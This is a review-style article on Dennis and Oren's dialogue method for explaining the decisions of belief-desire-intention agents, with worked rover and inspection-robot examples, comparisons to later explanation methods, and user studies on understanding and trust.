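# Louise Dennis on explaining the decisions of BDI agents through dialogue

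## How a BDI agent decides and how its reasoning is recorded

A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information the program stores about itself and its surroundings, which can be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to in order to achieve them. Engineers have built such agents for air traffic management and e-health, and some use them to make high-level decisions for robots. In practice, it has been fairly hard to extract the reasons for an agent's action, even though its beliefs and goals are stored as readable symbols, which ought to make the task easy, especially compared with a neural network.

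Louise Dennis, a Reader at the University of Manchester, works on agent programming languages, the verification of autonomous systems and ethical reasoning. Nir Oren, a professor at the University of Aberdeen, specialises in formal argumentation, computational trust and norm-based reasoning (University of Aberdeen, *Professor Nir Oren*). Their joint work on explanation grew out of conversations at *Dynamics of MultiAgent Systems*, a Lorentz Center workshop held in Leiden in December 2018. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described a system that answers a user's questions about what a robot did. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021), presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS, then proposed a dialogue in which user and agent compare their versions of events. Dennis and Oren expanded it into a journal article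 of the same title in 2022.

### SimpleBDI and the rover

For the dialogue Dennis and Oren defined a small language, SimpleBDI, which keeps only the core of the larger BDI languages. It is also the easiest place to see how such an agent reaches a decision. A SimpleBDI program is a library of plans, each of the form

π : B → [U, do(a)]

B is the guard, which lists the beliefs the agent must hold or lack before it can select the plan. U is a list of belief changes, written +b for adding the belief b and −b for removing it. The last part, a, is an action in the outside world, which is null for plans that only change beliefs. The library also contains an empty plan with no guard and no effects. It ranks below every other plan, so the agent still has a plan to select when no other applies.

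An agent receives information from outside as percepts, each of which adds or removes a belief. Percepts can arrive in batches, but a single batch cannot both add and remove the same belief. For mathematical convenience, the formal definition lists all the batches from the start, although a real robot does not have its future observations in advance.

The program then goes round three stages until the list is empty.

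1. In the perception stage, the agent takes the next batch of percepts and updates its beliefs.
2. In the plan selection stage, it checks every guard against those beliefs, collects the plans whose guards hold, and selects the one with the highest priority.
3. In the plan execution stage, it makes the selected plan's belief changes and performs the action.

The two versions of the language assign priority to plans differently. In the 2021 version, the order of the plans in the program determined their priority, so there were no ties. The 2022 version gives each plan a priority number, which two plans can share, and the agent picks at random between plans with equal priority. When plans tie, chance can therefore be part of the true explanation for why the agent chose one of them.

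Dennis and Oren's running example is a robot, such as a Mars rover, that has to drive to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drill there for a sample. Its program consists of four plans.

| Plan | Priority | Guard | Belief changes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the task | 4 | take_sample | add goal_at_location; remove take_sample | none |
| Go to the waypoint | 4 | goal_at_location, at_start, safe_terrain | remove at_start; add at_waypoint | move1 |
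| Go to the location | 2 | goal_at_location, at_waypoint, safe_terrain | remove at_waypoint and goal_at_location; add goal_take_sample and at_location | move2 |
| Drill | 1 | goal_take_sample, at_location | remove goal_take_sample | drill |

Suppose the first batch of percepts puts the rover at its start, on safe terrain, with a message asking for a sample. The trace is the time-ordered record of what follows. It has one entry per stage, and these are some of them:

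| Time | Stage | Beliefs | Selected plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | perception | none yet | none | none |
| 2 | execution | take_sample, at_start, safe_terrain | Accept the task | none |
| 5 | execution | goal_at_location, at_start, safe_terrain | Go to the waypoint | none |
| 6 | perception | goal_at_location, at_waypoint, safe_terrain | none | move1 |
| 8 | execution | goal_at_location, at_waypoint, safe_terrain | Go to the location | none |
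| 9 | perception | goal_take_sample, at_location, safe_terrain | none | move2 |
| 12 | perception | at_location, safe_terrain | none | drill |

An action appears in the trace one entry after the plan that caused it. To explain move1 at time 6, one finds the plan at time 5 and reads off the beliefs that satisfied its guard. Two of those, at_start and safe_terrain, came from percepts at time 0. The third, goal_at_location, came from the earlier plan that accepted the task, and that plan ran because of the message. The trace therefore records every step between the original request and drill.

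The priorities don't affect which plan is selected in this run, since only one of the four guards holds at each selection. The belief at_waypoint comes from the plan rather than from a percept. The plan adds it in the same step as it issues move1, on the assumption that the move succeeds. If the wheels had slipped and no percept had corrected the belief, the trace would still contain at_waypoint. An explanation based on that trace would be accurate about the agent's reasoning but wrong about where the rover was.

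Now suppose that at the waypoint a percept removes safe_terrain. The guard of the third plan fails, the agent selects the empty plan, and the rover stays put. The trace has no entry for a refusal. The safe_terrain belief is missing and move2 never appears, so staying put is harder to ask about than driving or drilling.

SimpleBDI has no separate category for goals, so it represents them as beliefs, such as goal_at_location, which plans add and remove. Other features of larger languages need similar workarounds. To perform one action and then another, for example, a programmer writes two plans. The first performs its action and adds a placeholder belief. The second has that belief as its guard, and it performs its action and removes the belief. Dennis and Oren argue that most programs in well-known BDI languages translate easily in this way. They accept that the translated programs are longer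 and more opaque, and that making the resulting explanations meaningful to a user would take real work. For instance, a user who asked why the agent performed the second action would be told that a placeholder belief held, which is accurate but unhelpful.

### Why a readable program can be hard to follow

The rover's four plans fit on a page, but plans in larger programs are usually nested. A high-level plan sets goals, lower-level plans achieve them, and those plans may set further goals. Dennis and Oren note that the lowest-level plans are often too fine-grained to understand easily and may rely on unintuitive programming constructs. The everyday vocabulary of beliefs and intentions makes single lines easier to understand, but it helps less with a long program. Dennis and Oren suspect that following such a program takes about as much effort as debugging one in any other language.

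BDI agents also react to events in a changing environment. An agent may be handling several events at once, and they can combine in ways the programmer did not foresee. Many BDI languages add rules for recovering from failed plans, and these rules interact with the rest of the agent's behaviour.

An explanation has to work backwards from an action that has already happened, whereas a programmer usually debugs by setting a breakpoint and running the program forwards from it. Running the program again may not reproduce the action. Earlier research by Koeman found that the most common failure in agent programs, not selecting the right action, usually stems from a fault far back in the run. The run therefore has to be recorded as it happens, and a poorly designed recorder uses a lot of computing resources.

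In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (2017), Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker measured how much several kinds of recording slow agents down and how much data they produce. Omniscient debugging means storing a run so that a programmer can step backwards through it afterwards. Their test system had four agents, written in a BDI language called GOAL, that controlled characters in a fast-moving game. They ran it ten times for one minute with each kind of recording. Without recording, the four agents together completed an average of 3,256 reasoning cycles per run. When the recorder stored each agent's complete state at every step, they completed only 316, and one minute produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data. When it stored only incoming percepts and messages, changes to beliefs and goals, and the line of code responsible, they completed 2,937 cycles and the record took 21 megabytes.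 A debugger can still rebuild any earlier state by applying the recorded changes in reverse.

The size of the slowdown, about 10%, matters because a recorder that slows the agent too much changes the behaviour it is supposed to capture. In a changing environment, an agent that reasons ten times more slowly will meet different situations and do different things. The authors checked for this with the light version and found that the same tests passed and failed with and without it. They had also tried recording only percepts and messages, which adds almost no overhead, but recovering an earlier state then requires rerunning the agent on the same input. That fails whenever the agent makes random choices, as SimpleBDI does between plans of equal priority.

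### The "Why did you do that?" button

Even with a compact log, someone has to find the few entries that matter. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed that agent programs could do part of this work because their behaviour has two basic sources: the beliefs and goals that supply reasons for acting, and the evaluation of the program's rules. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defined the idea formally for AgentSpeak, another BDI language, and implemented it. Winikoff explains an action by identifying an earlier point in the run where the program had a choice and a different choice would not have led to the action. There are usually many such points, so the system gives the closest one and lets the programmer ask "why?" again. Winikoff had some reason to expect this to be useful, since an earlier question-answering tool, the Whyline, had cut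 debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using the language Alice.

All of that work was for programmers, but Vincent Koeman, Dennis, Matt Webster, Michael Fisher and Koen Hindriks wanted to give the same kind of answer to the person using the robot. Several writers on robot ethics and regulation had by then called for a "why did you do that?" button, and the 2019 system is a prototype of one. It combines the light recording method with rules for answering questions. It works on programs in Gwendolen, a full BDI language that Dennis developed. A model checker can formally verify Gwendolen programs.

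Gwendolen plans contain more than SimpleBDI plans. Each has a triggering event as well as a guard, and the event is the arrival of a goal or the gain or loss of a belief. The body of the plan is a sequence of deeds, which may be actions, belief changes or new goals. The agent keeps its unfinished work in intentions. Each intention is a stack that pairs every deed with the event that put it there. The agent can have several intentions at once, and by default it works on one for a step, moves it to the back of a queue and takes up the next, so neighbouring log entries may belong to different tasks. In the earlier version, Winikoff assumed that the agent finishes one plan before anything else happens.

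The recorder makes an entry whenever the agent creates, selects or modifies an intention, finds that a plan's guard holds, selects a plan, performs an action, or changes its beliefs or goals. For Gwendolen, it also stores the plans available for selection. Every intention has an identification number, so the system can follow a single task through the interleaved log.

When the user asks why the agent performed an action, the system searches backwards from that entry. Reduced to its skeleton, the rule has two steps:

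why(action a) = the agent selected plan p, and a is among p's deeds, because why(selection of p)

why(selection of p) = p's guard held, and p's triggering event had occurred

At each step the system takes the most recent earlier entry that fits and concerns the same intention. It could keep going back, since the guard held because of certain beliefs, and each belief was there from the start, came from a percept, or came from another selected plan with its own guard and trigger. Every branch eventually ends in a percept or in something the programmer supplied at the beginning. Koeman and colleagues decided that an end user would rarely want all this, so by default the answer stops once it has given the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention. The user can then ask for more.

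One of their tutorial programs controls a robot whose goal is to hold some rubble. A user can ask why it performed the action lift_rubble. Clicking an underlined phrase in the reply opens a further question, in this case why the agent believed at(5, 5), its position on a grid.

The designers made two other decisions about what to tell users. Their answers state that the agent selected a plan containing the action, which Winikoff's leave implicit. They also omit that the plan's earlier steps had succeeded, which Winikoff's include. Both choices seem sensible, but they rest on the designers' view of what users want to hear and not on any test.

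The system uses a predicate dictionary to turn logic into English. For each application, someone writes a phrase for every predicate, so that state(X), for example, becomes a statement that the robot is in state X. A separate translation covers the language's own symbols, such as "+!", which becomes "added the goal". This is simple and it works, but the explanation depends on the person who wrote the phrases. A misleading entry would produce a fluent but misleading answer even if the trace were accurate.

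The most realistic trial concerned an unmanned aircraft that inspects offshore structures. Its agent has to decide how to fly between an oil rig's legs, taking into account how strong the wind is, where it is blowing from and how much risk is acceptable. The application's developers helped write the dictionary, which translates enactRoute(route2, t2) as "enact route2 with target t2". That phrase would mean little to a layperson, but the intended readers were experts in flying unmanned aircraft and inspecting offshore assets. The developers, when shown sample explanations, confirmed that these would be useful to them.

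That was the only check on whether the explanations suited their readers. It was informal, covered one application, and involved no end users, only people who had built the software and guided the wording. The presentation was also unfinished. An explanation might list the value of each variable separately, although a reader would expect the values to be filled in already. Koeman and colleagues call the system a prototype and say that a full evaluation was still to come.

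The prototype also could not answer why-not questions, although Winikoff's system for programmers already could. The prototype's rules need a recorded event to start from, and an action that never happened leaves no record. This is a serious gap for end users, who are often puzzled because the agent did not do what they expected. Someone watching the rover sit at its waypoint wants to know why it has not driven on. The dialogue that Dennis and Oren designed next lets a user begin with that question.

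## How the dialogue finds where user and agent disagree

Someone who asks why the rover has not left its waypoint has in mind a version of events in which it drove on. Dennis and Oren treat an explanation as a search for the point where the user's version differs from the rover's trace. If the trace is correct, the difference reveals a mistaken assumption by the user, and finding that mistake explains the rover's behaviour. People explain things to each other in a similar way, skipping what the listener already knows and using the listener's questions to find the part that needs explaining.

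An outside observer can see only the actions in a run, so every dialogue starts with a participant asking why an action did or did not happen at a particular time.

### What each participant holds

The dialogue needs two versions of events, whereas the "why did you do that?" button needed only the robot's log. Dennis and Oren represent each participant by three traces of equal length:

- M is the participant's own trace, with its own plan library. The participant takes this version to be correct.
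- O is a partial picture of the other participant's trace. It starts out blank and fills up as the other participant makes assertions.
- Ō records the other participant's denials, for instance that an action happened or that a belief held.

They expect the participants to be a human and the BDI agent itself, though two outside observers could use the same dialogue to discuss a third agent.

Blank entries never count as differences. A disagreement comes to light only when M conflicts with something in O or Ō, and it can concern any of these:

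- a belief that one participant's trace contains at some time and the other's lacks;
- the plan library, when one participant has a plan that the other lacks or they rank two plans differently;
- the plan that the agent selected at some time;
- a percept, when the participants differ about what information reached the agent;
- the action that the agent performed.

A disagreement about an action usually results from some other difference between the user and the agent. If both run the program correctly, their traces can diverge only because they have different plans, priorities, percepts or starting beliefs. They use the dialogue to work back from the action towards that difference.

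### The moves

| Move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Why did action A not happen? | A did happen; or, why should A have happened? |
| Why did action A happen? | A did not happen; or, the agent selected plan P one step earlier |
| The agent selected plan P | Accept; ask why; P is not in my library; the agent selected plan Q instead |
| The agent selected plan Q instead | Accept; ask why; Q is not in my library; P takes precedence over Q |
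| Why did the agent select P? | Each belief in P's guard held, from one stated time to another |
| Belief B held over an interval | Accept; ask why; B did not hold for some period up to the end of that interval |
| Belief B did not hold over an interval | Accept; ask why not |
| Why did B hold, or not hold? | A percept added or removed B; or, the agent selected a plan that did so |

Participants can ask questions without committing to anything, but they can assert only what their own traces contain. Because of this rule, if a participant's picture of the other is accurate before a move, it is still accurate afterward. The rule also prevents the formal participants from bluffing or misremembering, though a human user might do either.

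A participant who asserts a belief must give the longest stretch over which it held. The other participant can deny part of that stretch, and the first must then accept the denial or ask why the belief was absent. Participants may not simply insist that the belief held or repeat an earlier move. The dialogue ends when every move has received a suitable reply.

### The rover at the waypoint

In the first worked example, the rover has reached its waypoint and a percept has removed safe_terrain. The human's trace lacks that percept and has the rover performing move2 at time 17, while in the rover's trace it stays put.

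The human opens with "Why Not move2 at 17". The rover's trace has no entry for move2, so the rover asks why move2 should have happened. This makes the why-not question answerable, because the human's trace does contain move2, together with a plan and a guard that the two participants can examine.

The human replies that at time 16 the agent selected the plan for driving to the location, and the rover asks why. The plan's guard has three parts, and the human asserts each in turn. The rover agrees that at_waypoint held from time 14 until at least 16, and that the goal of reaching the location held from time 11 until at least 16. When the human asserts that safe_terrain held from time 6 until at least 16, the rover objects that this belief was absent from time 15 onward. The human asks why, and the rover cites a percept at time 15 that removed it.

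The questions stop at the percept because it comes from outside the program. If a faulty sensor had reported safe ground as unsafe, the dialogue would end at the same percept, and the human would learn what the rover had registered but not that the reading was wrong.

The dialogue takes twelve moves to establish that the rover had stopped registering the terrain as safe, by checking which of the three beliefs the user had wrong. A person would have explained this in one sentence, but would first have had to guess which belief was mistaken.

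### Walls before barrels

In the second example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. Its daily inspection can cover the walls, the barrels or both, and this time both are due. The human expects the walls to come first and asks why the robot did not inspect them at time 14. As before, the robot returns the question. The human asserts that the robot selected the wall plan at time 13, and the robot counters that it selected the barrel plan. The human then states that the wall plan has precedence in the human's library, which ends the dialogue.

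In the 2021 version by Dennis and Oren, the robot's library ranked barrels above walls. The 2022 version gives the two plans equal priority, so the robot had picked between them at random. By the end of that dialogue, the robot's model of the human contains a ranking that conflicts with the tie in its own library. The robot has therefore found the source of the disagreement, but the human has learned only that the robot selected a different plan. Dennis and Oren acknowledge this and write that passing the information on lies outside the dialogue but "is easily done". That is probably right as engineering, but the dialogue itself doesn't give the answer to the person who asked the question.

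The precedence move would not have helped the human here. The 2022 rules let a participant make this move when two plans tie, but the listener then records a strict ranking. If the robot had used it for its own tied plans, the human would have wrongly concluded that barrels outrank walls.

### What the proofs guarantee

Dennis and Oren prove that an open move always has a legal reply, because every action, plan selection and belief in a SimpleBDI trace has a recorded cause. A participant can therefore support anything it has asserted. If a belief was absent from the start, the rules let the participant cite the belief's absence at time 0.

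They also prove that every dialogue terminates. Explaining an action means naming an earlier plan, and explaining the plan means naming beliefs that held before the agent selected it. Some replies, such as naming a rival plan or denying a belief, stay at the same time point, but the rules prevent participants from making them indefinitely. The dialogue must therefore eventually close or move to an earlier time, and it cannot go back past time 0.

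Dennis and Oren's upper bound on the number of moves in a dialogue is O(g^(Tk)), where g is the number of beliefs in a plan's guard, T is the number of time points and k is the number of plans in the library. Each question about a plan can open g branches, one for each belief in its guard, and the exponent limits how often this branching can recur. The bound is very loose: with three beliefs per guard, four plans and 18 time points, roughly the rover's case, it allows about 10³⁴ moves, while the printed dialogue has twelve. It grows exponentially with the number of plans, because k is in the exponent, although Dennis and Oren describe the growth as polynomial in the size of the plan library and the guard. Their ban on repeated moves implies a much lower bound, since a dialogue cannot be longer than the number of distinct moves. That number is about bT² + kT + k², where b is the number of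 different beliefs.

The main result is that when two participants' traces contain different actions at the same time, at least one possible dialogue between them ends with an unknown plan, a claim of precedence or a percept, which are the places where a root cause can lie. Different actions imply different selected plans. Either one participant lacks the other's plan, or they rank the plans differently, or they disagree about whether a guard held. In the last case they disagree about a belief, which came from a percept or an earlier plan. If it came from an earlier plan, the same argument applies at an earlier time.

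So the participants can reach the root cause, but they may not. Suppose the human had asked why the rover *did* perform move2. The rover could have replied that it did not, and the dialogue would have ended without reaching the cause. The rover could also respond to the human's assertion of at_waypoint by asking where that belief came from, and trace it back to the original request, even though both sides agree about all of it. The result also does not cover traces that contain the same actions but differ in their beliefs.

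The 2022 article adds a strategy to keep questions focused on disagreements. A participant may ask why something happened or held only if its own trace lacks it, and why something did not happen or hold only if its own trace contains it. The participant asks such a question whenever one is available, choosing at random if there are several. A human whose trace contains move2 can then open only with the why-not question, which rules out the dead end above. The rover cannot ask why at_waypoint held, because its own trace contains that belief. Dennis and Oren prove that a legal reply always exists under these restrictions. They do not prove that every dialogue following the strategy reaches the root cause, though the strategy clearly makes reaching it more likely.

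The strategy suits participants who have already noticed a difference. Participants who only want to confirm that their versions match might have to go through their entire traces. Dennis and Oren leave that case to future work.

### How far this is from a conversation with a user

All these results assume that both participants apply the rules of SimpleBDI correctly to their own version of the program. But people forget facts and overlook rules. A user might have the right plans and percepts and still fail to work out what follows from them. The dialogue would then have no differing plan or percept to find, because the mistake lies in the user's reasoning. Dennis and Oren describe allowing for fallible participants as an important extension.

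A single run may also reveal only one of several differences. The participants are supposed to correct their versions and start again, but the dialogue does not specify how, and it has no move for withdrawing a belief partway through.

I would put more weight on where the user's trace comes from.

The implementation, written in Python, runs two software agents on the same kind of program and gives each its own percepts. It compares their actions and starts a dialogue where the actions differ. The participant labelled "human" is one of these agents, so it has a complete trace, including every belief at every time step. A real user would have a few expectations at most, and would struggle to state that a goal had held from time 11 until at least 16.

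Dennis and Oren chose the two printed dialogues from a large number because these made intuitive sense. Many of the others contained digressions that look redundant to a human reader. The utterances are close to program code because turning them into natural language was outside the project. No users tested the system. Dennis and Oren expected it to improve understanding, based on research into related systems.

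### Two later methods that start from a trace

Two methods published in 2026 also explain BDI agents from recorded runs, but they produce a single answer instead of a dialogue. Both work with AgentSpeak, and the second also covers Jason, a practical programming language based on it.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, object that a user of the dialogue may have to ask a long chain of follow-up questions before reaching the decisive fact. They cite the 2021 version. The later strategy removes questions about agreed points, but the user still has to go back one step at a time, so the objection largely stands. Their own method answers contrastive questions, of the form "why did you do X rather than Y?", in four steps:

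1. Find the plan that produced X.
2. Find a plan in the library that would have produced Y. If there are several, take the one whose trigger and guard most resemble those of the first plan.
3. List the conditions that the second plan requires and the first does not.
4. For each of these, search back through the trace for the last event that made it false before the agent selected the first plan.

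In one test, a household robot orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. The robot fetches beer only if it believes the fridge contains some, and the trace shows when it lost that belief. The other tests involve a cleaning robot that skips a crowded dining room and a car that turns left instead of right. For the car, the decisive event is losing the belief that the route goes right. A passenger would want to know why the car lost that belief, and the reason, a report of heavy traffic, appears earlier in the trace. Davies and Esfandiari can extend an answer back to such earlier causes if the trace records enough links between events. The three tests show that the method works on small programs, but they did not involve users.

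*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, explains an action by listing the goals, beliefs and preferences behind it. It builds on a filter that Winikoff (2026) defined in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* for a simplified model of BDI programs. The filter keeps only the reasons that help explain why the agent chose X over Y. In Winikoff's example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, but only two remain when the user asks why it did not use a colleague's card: its own card was available, and it preferred to use its own.

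AgentSpeaX attaches a time to each reason and works from the plans as they ran, so it can distinguish several runs of the same plan. It also defines two messages, AskWhy and TellWhy, that let one agent request an explanation from another. Winikoff and colleagues criticise the dialogue for relying on machinery that runs alongside the agent's execution. This contrast seems overdrawn, since AgentSpeaX also uses a separate explainer and the dialogue's traces follow directly from the rules of SimpleBDI. AgentSpeaX has a clearer advantage in handling a language that programmers use. However, its case study used a trace translated by hand, and its explanations were not tested on users.

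Both methods are quicker for the user, but they have much less information about what the user believes. Ex-Plan needs an event that did happen and an explicit alternative, and AgentSpeaX returns an empty answer about an action that did not occur, so neither can start from a bare question about why the rover has not moved. Both would also have trouble with the inspection robot. Ex-Plan would pick out the condition that a wall inspection was due, but would find no event that had made it false. Davies and Esfandiari accept that when both plans were possible, their method cannot explain the choice unless the trace records how the agent made it. AgentSpeaX can report a preference between two available plans, but this robot had no such preference.

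## Whether such explanations help people understand and trust a system

Dennis and Oren had not tested their explanations on end users, and neither had the designers of the earlier button. Dennis and three Manchester colleagues, Yifan Xu, Joe Collenette and Clare Dixon, then adapted the dialogue to a simpler kind of program and tried it on 24 people. Their study is the closest of those described here to a user test of the dialogue itself.

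### The Covid advice study

The program gave advice on Covid-19 restrictions, such as whether two people could meet. It is a rule-based system that starts from a list of facts, applies if-then rules to reach conclusions, and treats anything it cannot prove as false. Unlike a BDI agent, it has no goals, plans or percepts, performs no actions, and does not reason in time steps. But a user can ask about the facts and rules behind its conclusions, much as they can ask about the plans and beliefs behind a BDI agent's actions.

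In *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems* (2023), Xu, Collenette and colleagues give the user and the system separate sets of facts and rules. If one participant asks why the other believes something, the other replies that it was an initial fact or names the rule that produced it. The reply to a why-not question is another question, as in Dennis and Oren's dialogue. The exchange ends when a participant declares that one side has a fact or rule that the other lacks.

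That closing declaration fixes a weakness of the original dialogue, in which the inspection robot could find the source of a disagreement without sharing it. Xu and colleagues also prove that every dialogue ends with a participant naming a real difference, whereas the earlier guarantee was only that at least one dialogue would. Their proof assumes that both participants reason correctly and that the proofs involved are finite.

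In one example, Harry and Sara want to meet, which the rules allow if both are vaccinated and neither has symptoms or an alert from a contact-tracing app. The system has no record of Harry's vaccination, so it advises against meeting. The user asks why they may not meet, and the system asks why the user thinks they may. The user picks "a rule" from a menu, then the specific rule from a list. The system checks the rule's conditions against its own facts, finds that it cannot prove Harry is vaccinated, and asks why the user believes he is. The user answers that it was an initial fact, and the dialogue ends.

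The menus keep the dialogue within the rules even if the user reasons badly or does not know which replies are allowed. They also remove much of the difficulty a real user would face. The researchers supplied each participant's facts and rules, so participants did not have to work out their own beliefs.

*Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems* (Xu, Collenette and colleagues, 2022) reports that the volunteers were staff and students in the researchers' own department, computer science at Manchester. The 2022 and 2023 papers appear to describe the same 24 people, since the design and main counts match. In each of six scenarios, the system reached a conclusion that the user's own facts and rules did not support. Each person did two scenarios, one with the dialogue and one with a proof tree, a diagram of the facts and rules behind the conclusion, so four people saw each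 combination of scenario and explanation. Afterwards, participants rated the explanation from 0 to 4 and wrote what they thought the difference was.

| Scenario | Nodes in tree | Source of disagreement | Correct with tree | Correct with dialogue | Ease of tree | Ease of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | System lacks a fact | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14 | User lacks a fact | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
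| 3 | 18 | User lacks a rule | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | System lacks a rule | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 7 | System lacks a fact | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 6 | Rules differ | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 | 3 |

Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the dialogue, and 18 found it easy. Across the six scenarios, 87.5% of answers were correct with the dialogue and 62.5% with the tree. But the whole advantage comes from scenarios 1 and 4, where the tree was a single node showing that the system could not prove the conclusion, and nobody could find the disagreement from that. In the other four scenarios, 14 of 16 answers were correct with the dialogue (87.5%) and 15 of 16 with the tree (93.75%).

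The dialogue works better than an explanation without reasons, but there is no evidence here that it works better than a real proof tree at helping people find a disagreement. Even the first result may depend on a weak comparison. To conduct the dialogue, the system had to work out which conditions had failed, and it could have printed them as a static list. Comparing the dialogue with such a list would show whether people benefited from the conversation or just from the extra information.

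The preference for dialogue is harder to dismiss. Only eight people saw a one-node tree, so at least 12 of the other 16 also preferred the dialogue. In the four scenarios with larger trees, people rated the dialogue somewhat easier (2.8 against 2.3), while both formats averaged about 2.2 for helpfulness. In scenario 3, which had the largest tree, people rated the dialogue twice as easy but did no better with it. Xu and colleagues think dialogue may become the better format as trees grow, though they warn that four people per cell are too few to establish this.

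The written answers were also awkward to score. Xu and colleagues accepted very short answers, such as "There was a different rule", which a participant might have taken from the dialogue's closing declaration without following the reasoning.

### Four different outcomes

The Covid study measured understanding and liking, and the results for the two differed. People understand a system if they can say why it did something or predict what it will do next. They like an explanation if they prefer it or rate it highly. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, which researchers often measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the autonomous system".

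Warranted trust is trust that the system's reliability justifies. Trust should rise when the system is right and fall when it is wrong, so an explanation should not raise trust regardless of whether the system deserves it. For example, if the rover stops because a faulty sensor has reported safe ground as unsafe, a good explanation should make its operator trust the sensor less.

Dennis's papers give trust as a main reason for explanation. *Eliciting Explainability Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (Taylor, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) calls explainable autonomous systems "increasingly essential for engendering trust". An earlier set of principles, which Dennis wrote with colleagues and representatives of Britain's nuclear regulator, sets a standard closer to warranted trust. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor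 and Farrell, 2022), those principles call for autonomous components to be "demonstrably trustworthy" to operators, which is possible only if the components are reliable.

The Covid study did not measure trust of either kind, although its scenarios would have suited the purpose. In some scenarios the system lacked information that the user had, and in others the reverse was true. Asking people afterwards whether they would follow the advice would have shown whether the dialogue helped them tell these cases apart.

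### What people want to be told

Winikoff's group has tested which ingredients of a BDI explanation people prefer. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Each participant read five explanations built from different combinations of four ingredients:

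- beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available;
- desires, such as wanting to let the user catch the bus;
- valuings, which give a reason for preferring one option, such as that the bus is faster than walking and speed matters most to this user;
- links, which connect one step to a later one, such as that catching the bus requires a ticket.

Participants ranked the explanation with beliefs and valuings highest. Including a valuing multiplied an explanation's odds of being preferred by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including a link lowered the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained one, so its length may have caused the drop. Participants did not rank the shortest explanations highest either, which counts against designs that give a single belief or goal.

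SimpleBDI ranks plans by priority number, but the language has no place for the reasons behind the ranking. If the inspection robot really did rank barrels above walls, the dialogue could reveal the ranking but not why barrels were more urgent. Such reasons mattered most to SAM's audience, and a programmer would have to add them.

The survey also asked whether people trusted SAM because it could explain itself. Among 74 respondents, the answers correlated moderately (0.46) with trust in technology generally. Background attitudes therefore matter but don't fully determine the answers, so explanations could also have an effect. The survey could not show whether they do, because every participant saw explanations. Winikoff and Sidorenko write that explanation through dialogue, including Dennis and Oren's approach, still needs evaluation.

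A second survey looked at when people want an explanation as well as what it should contain. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described household scenarios to 33 students and academics. In one, a user asks a robot to put the cups from a table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups. Participants rated their surprise, said whether they wanted an explanation, and scored six possible explanations from 1 to 5.

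Each extra point of surprise roughly tripled the odds of wanting an explanation (odds ratio 3.3, 95% interval 1.9 to 5.6). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 120 responses came from the 33 people and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Still, the result is in the expected direction, and it suits a dialogue that starts when a user notices something unexpected.

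| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

The low score for goals is surprising, because two earlier studies of 30 and 38 people, which Luckcuck and colleagues review, found that people often prefer explanations that mention the goal. The most likely reason is that in the kitchen the user had set the goal. Someone who has just asked a robot to load the dishwasher already knows that this is its goal.

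Users of Dennis and Oren's dialogue also reach the content that survey respondents rated highest, such as the fact that the rover no longer believed the terrain was safe. The survey results support giving users that fact, but they don't support using a long exchange to reach it.

Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect to follow each action. When its next action is not on the list, the robot explains itself and then adds the action, assuming the user will expect it from then on. The explanation gives the conditions that led to the current plan and the steps that will change one of them. For example, a robot going to the dishwasher would say that the door is closed and that it is about to open it. They ran this method in a simulated household but did not test its explanations on people. If a user forgot or misunderstood the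 first explanation, the robot would not give another one unprompted.

### When an explanation lowers confidence

None of these surveys compared people who received explanations with people who did not. Winikoff made that comparison in the 2026 study of contrastive explanations, and the results did not match the predictions.

Participants read about two systems, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group read full explanations, a second read the shorter contrastive ones, and a third read none. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

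Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems, with medians of 3.5 and 3.67 on a five-point scale, against 3.0 and 3.17. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had read no explanation, whose medians were 3.33 and 3.5. The study therefore supports choosing a short explanation over a long one, but gives no clear evidence that adding an explanation raises trust.

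Participants also judged whether the system had done the right thing. In two situations, those who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that it had than those who had read no explanation. Yet participants preferred the full explanation in these same two situations when shown both kinds side by side.

Winikoff suspects that explanations lower confidence when they are too long or complex. A contrastive explanation can also fail if it compares the action with an alternative the reader did not have in mind. In one pancake scenario, the explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. A reader who had not been thinking of tossing it would have missed the relevant reason. Dennis and Oren's dialogue has an advantage here because it starts from what the user expected to happen.

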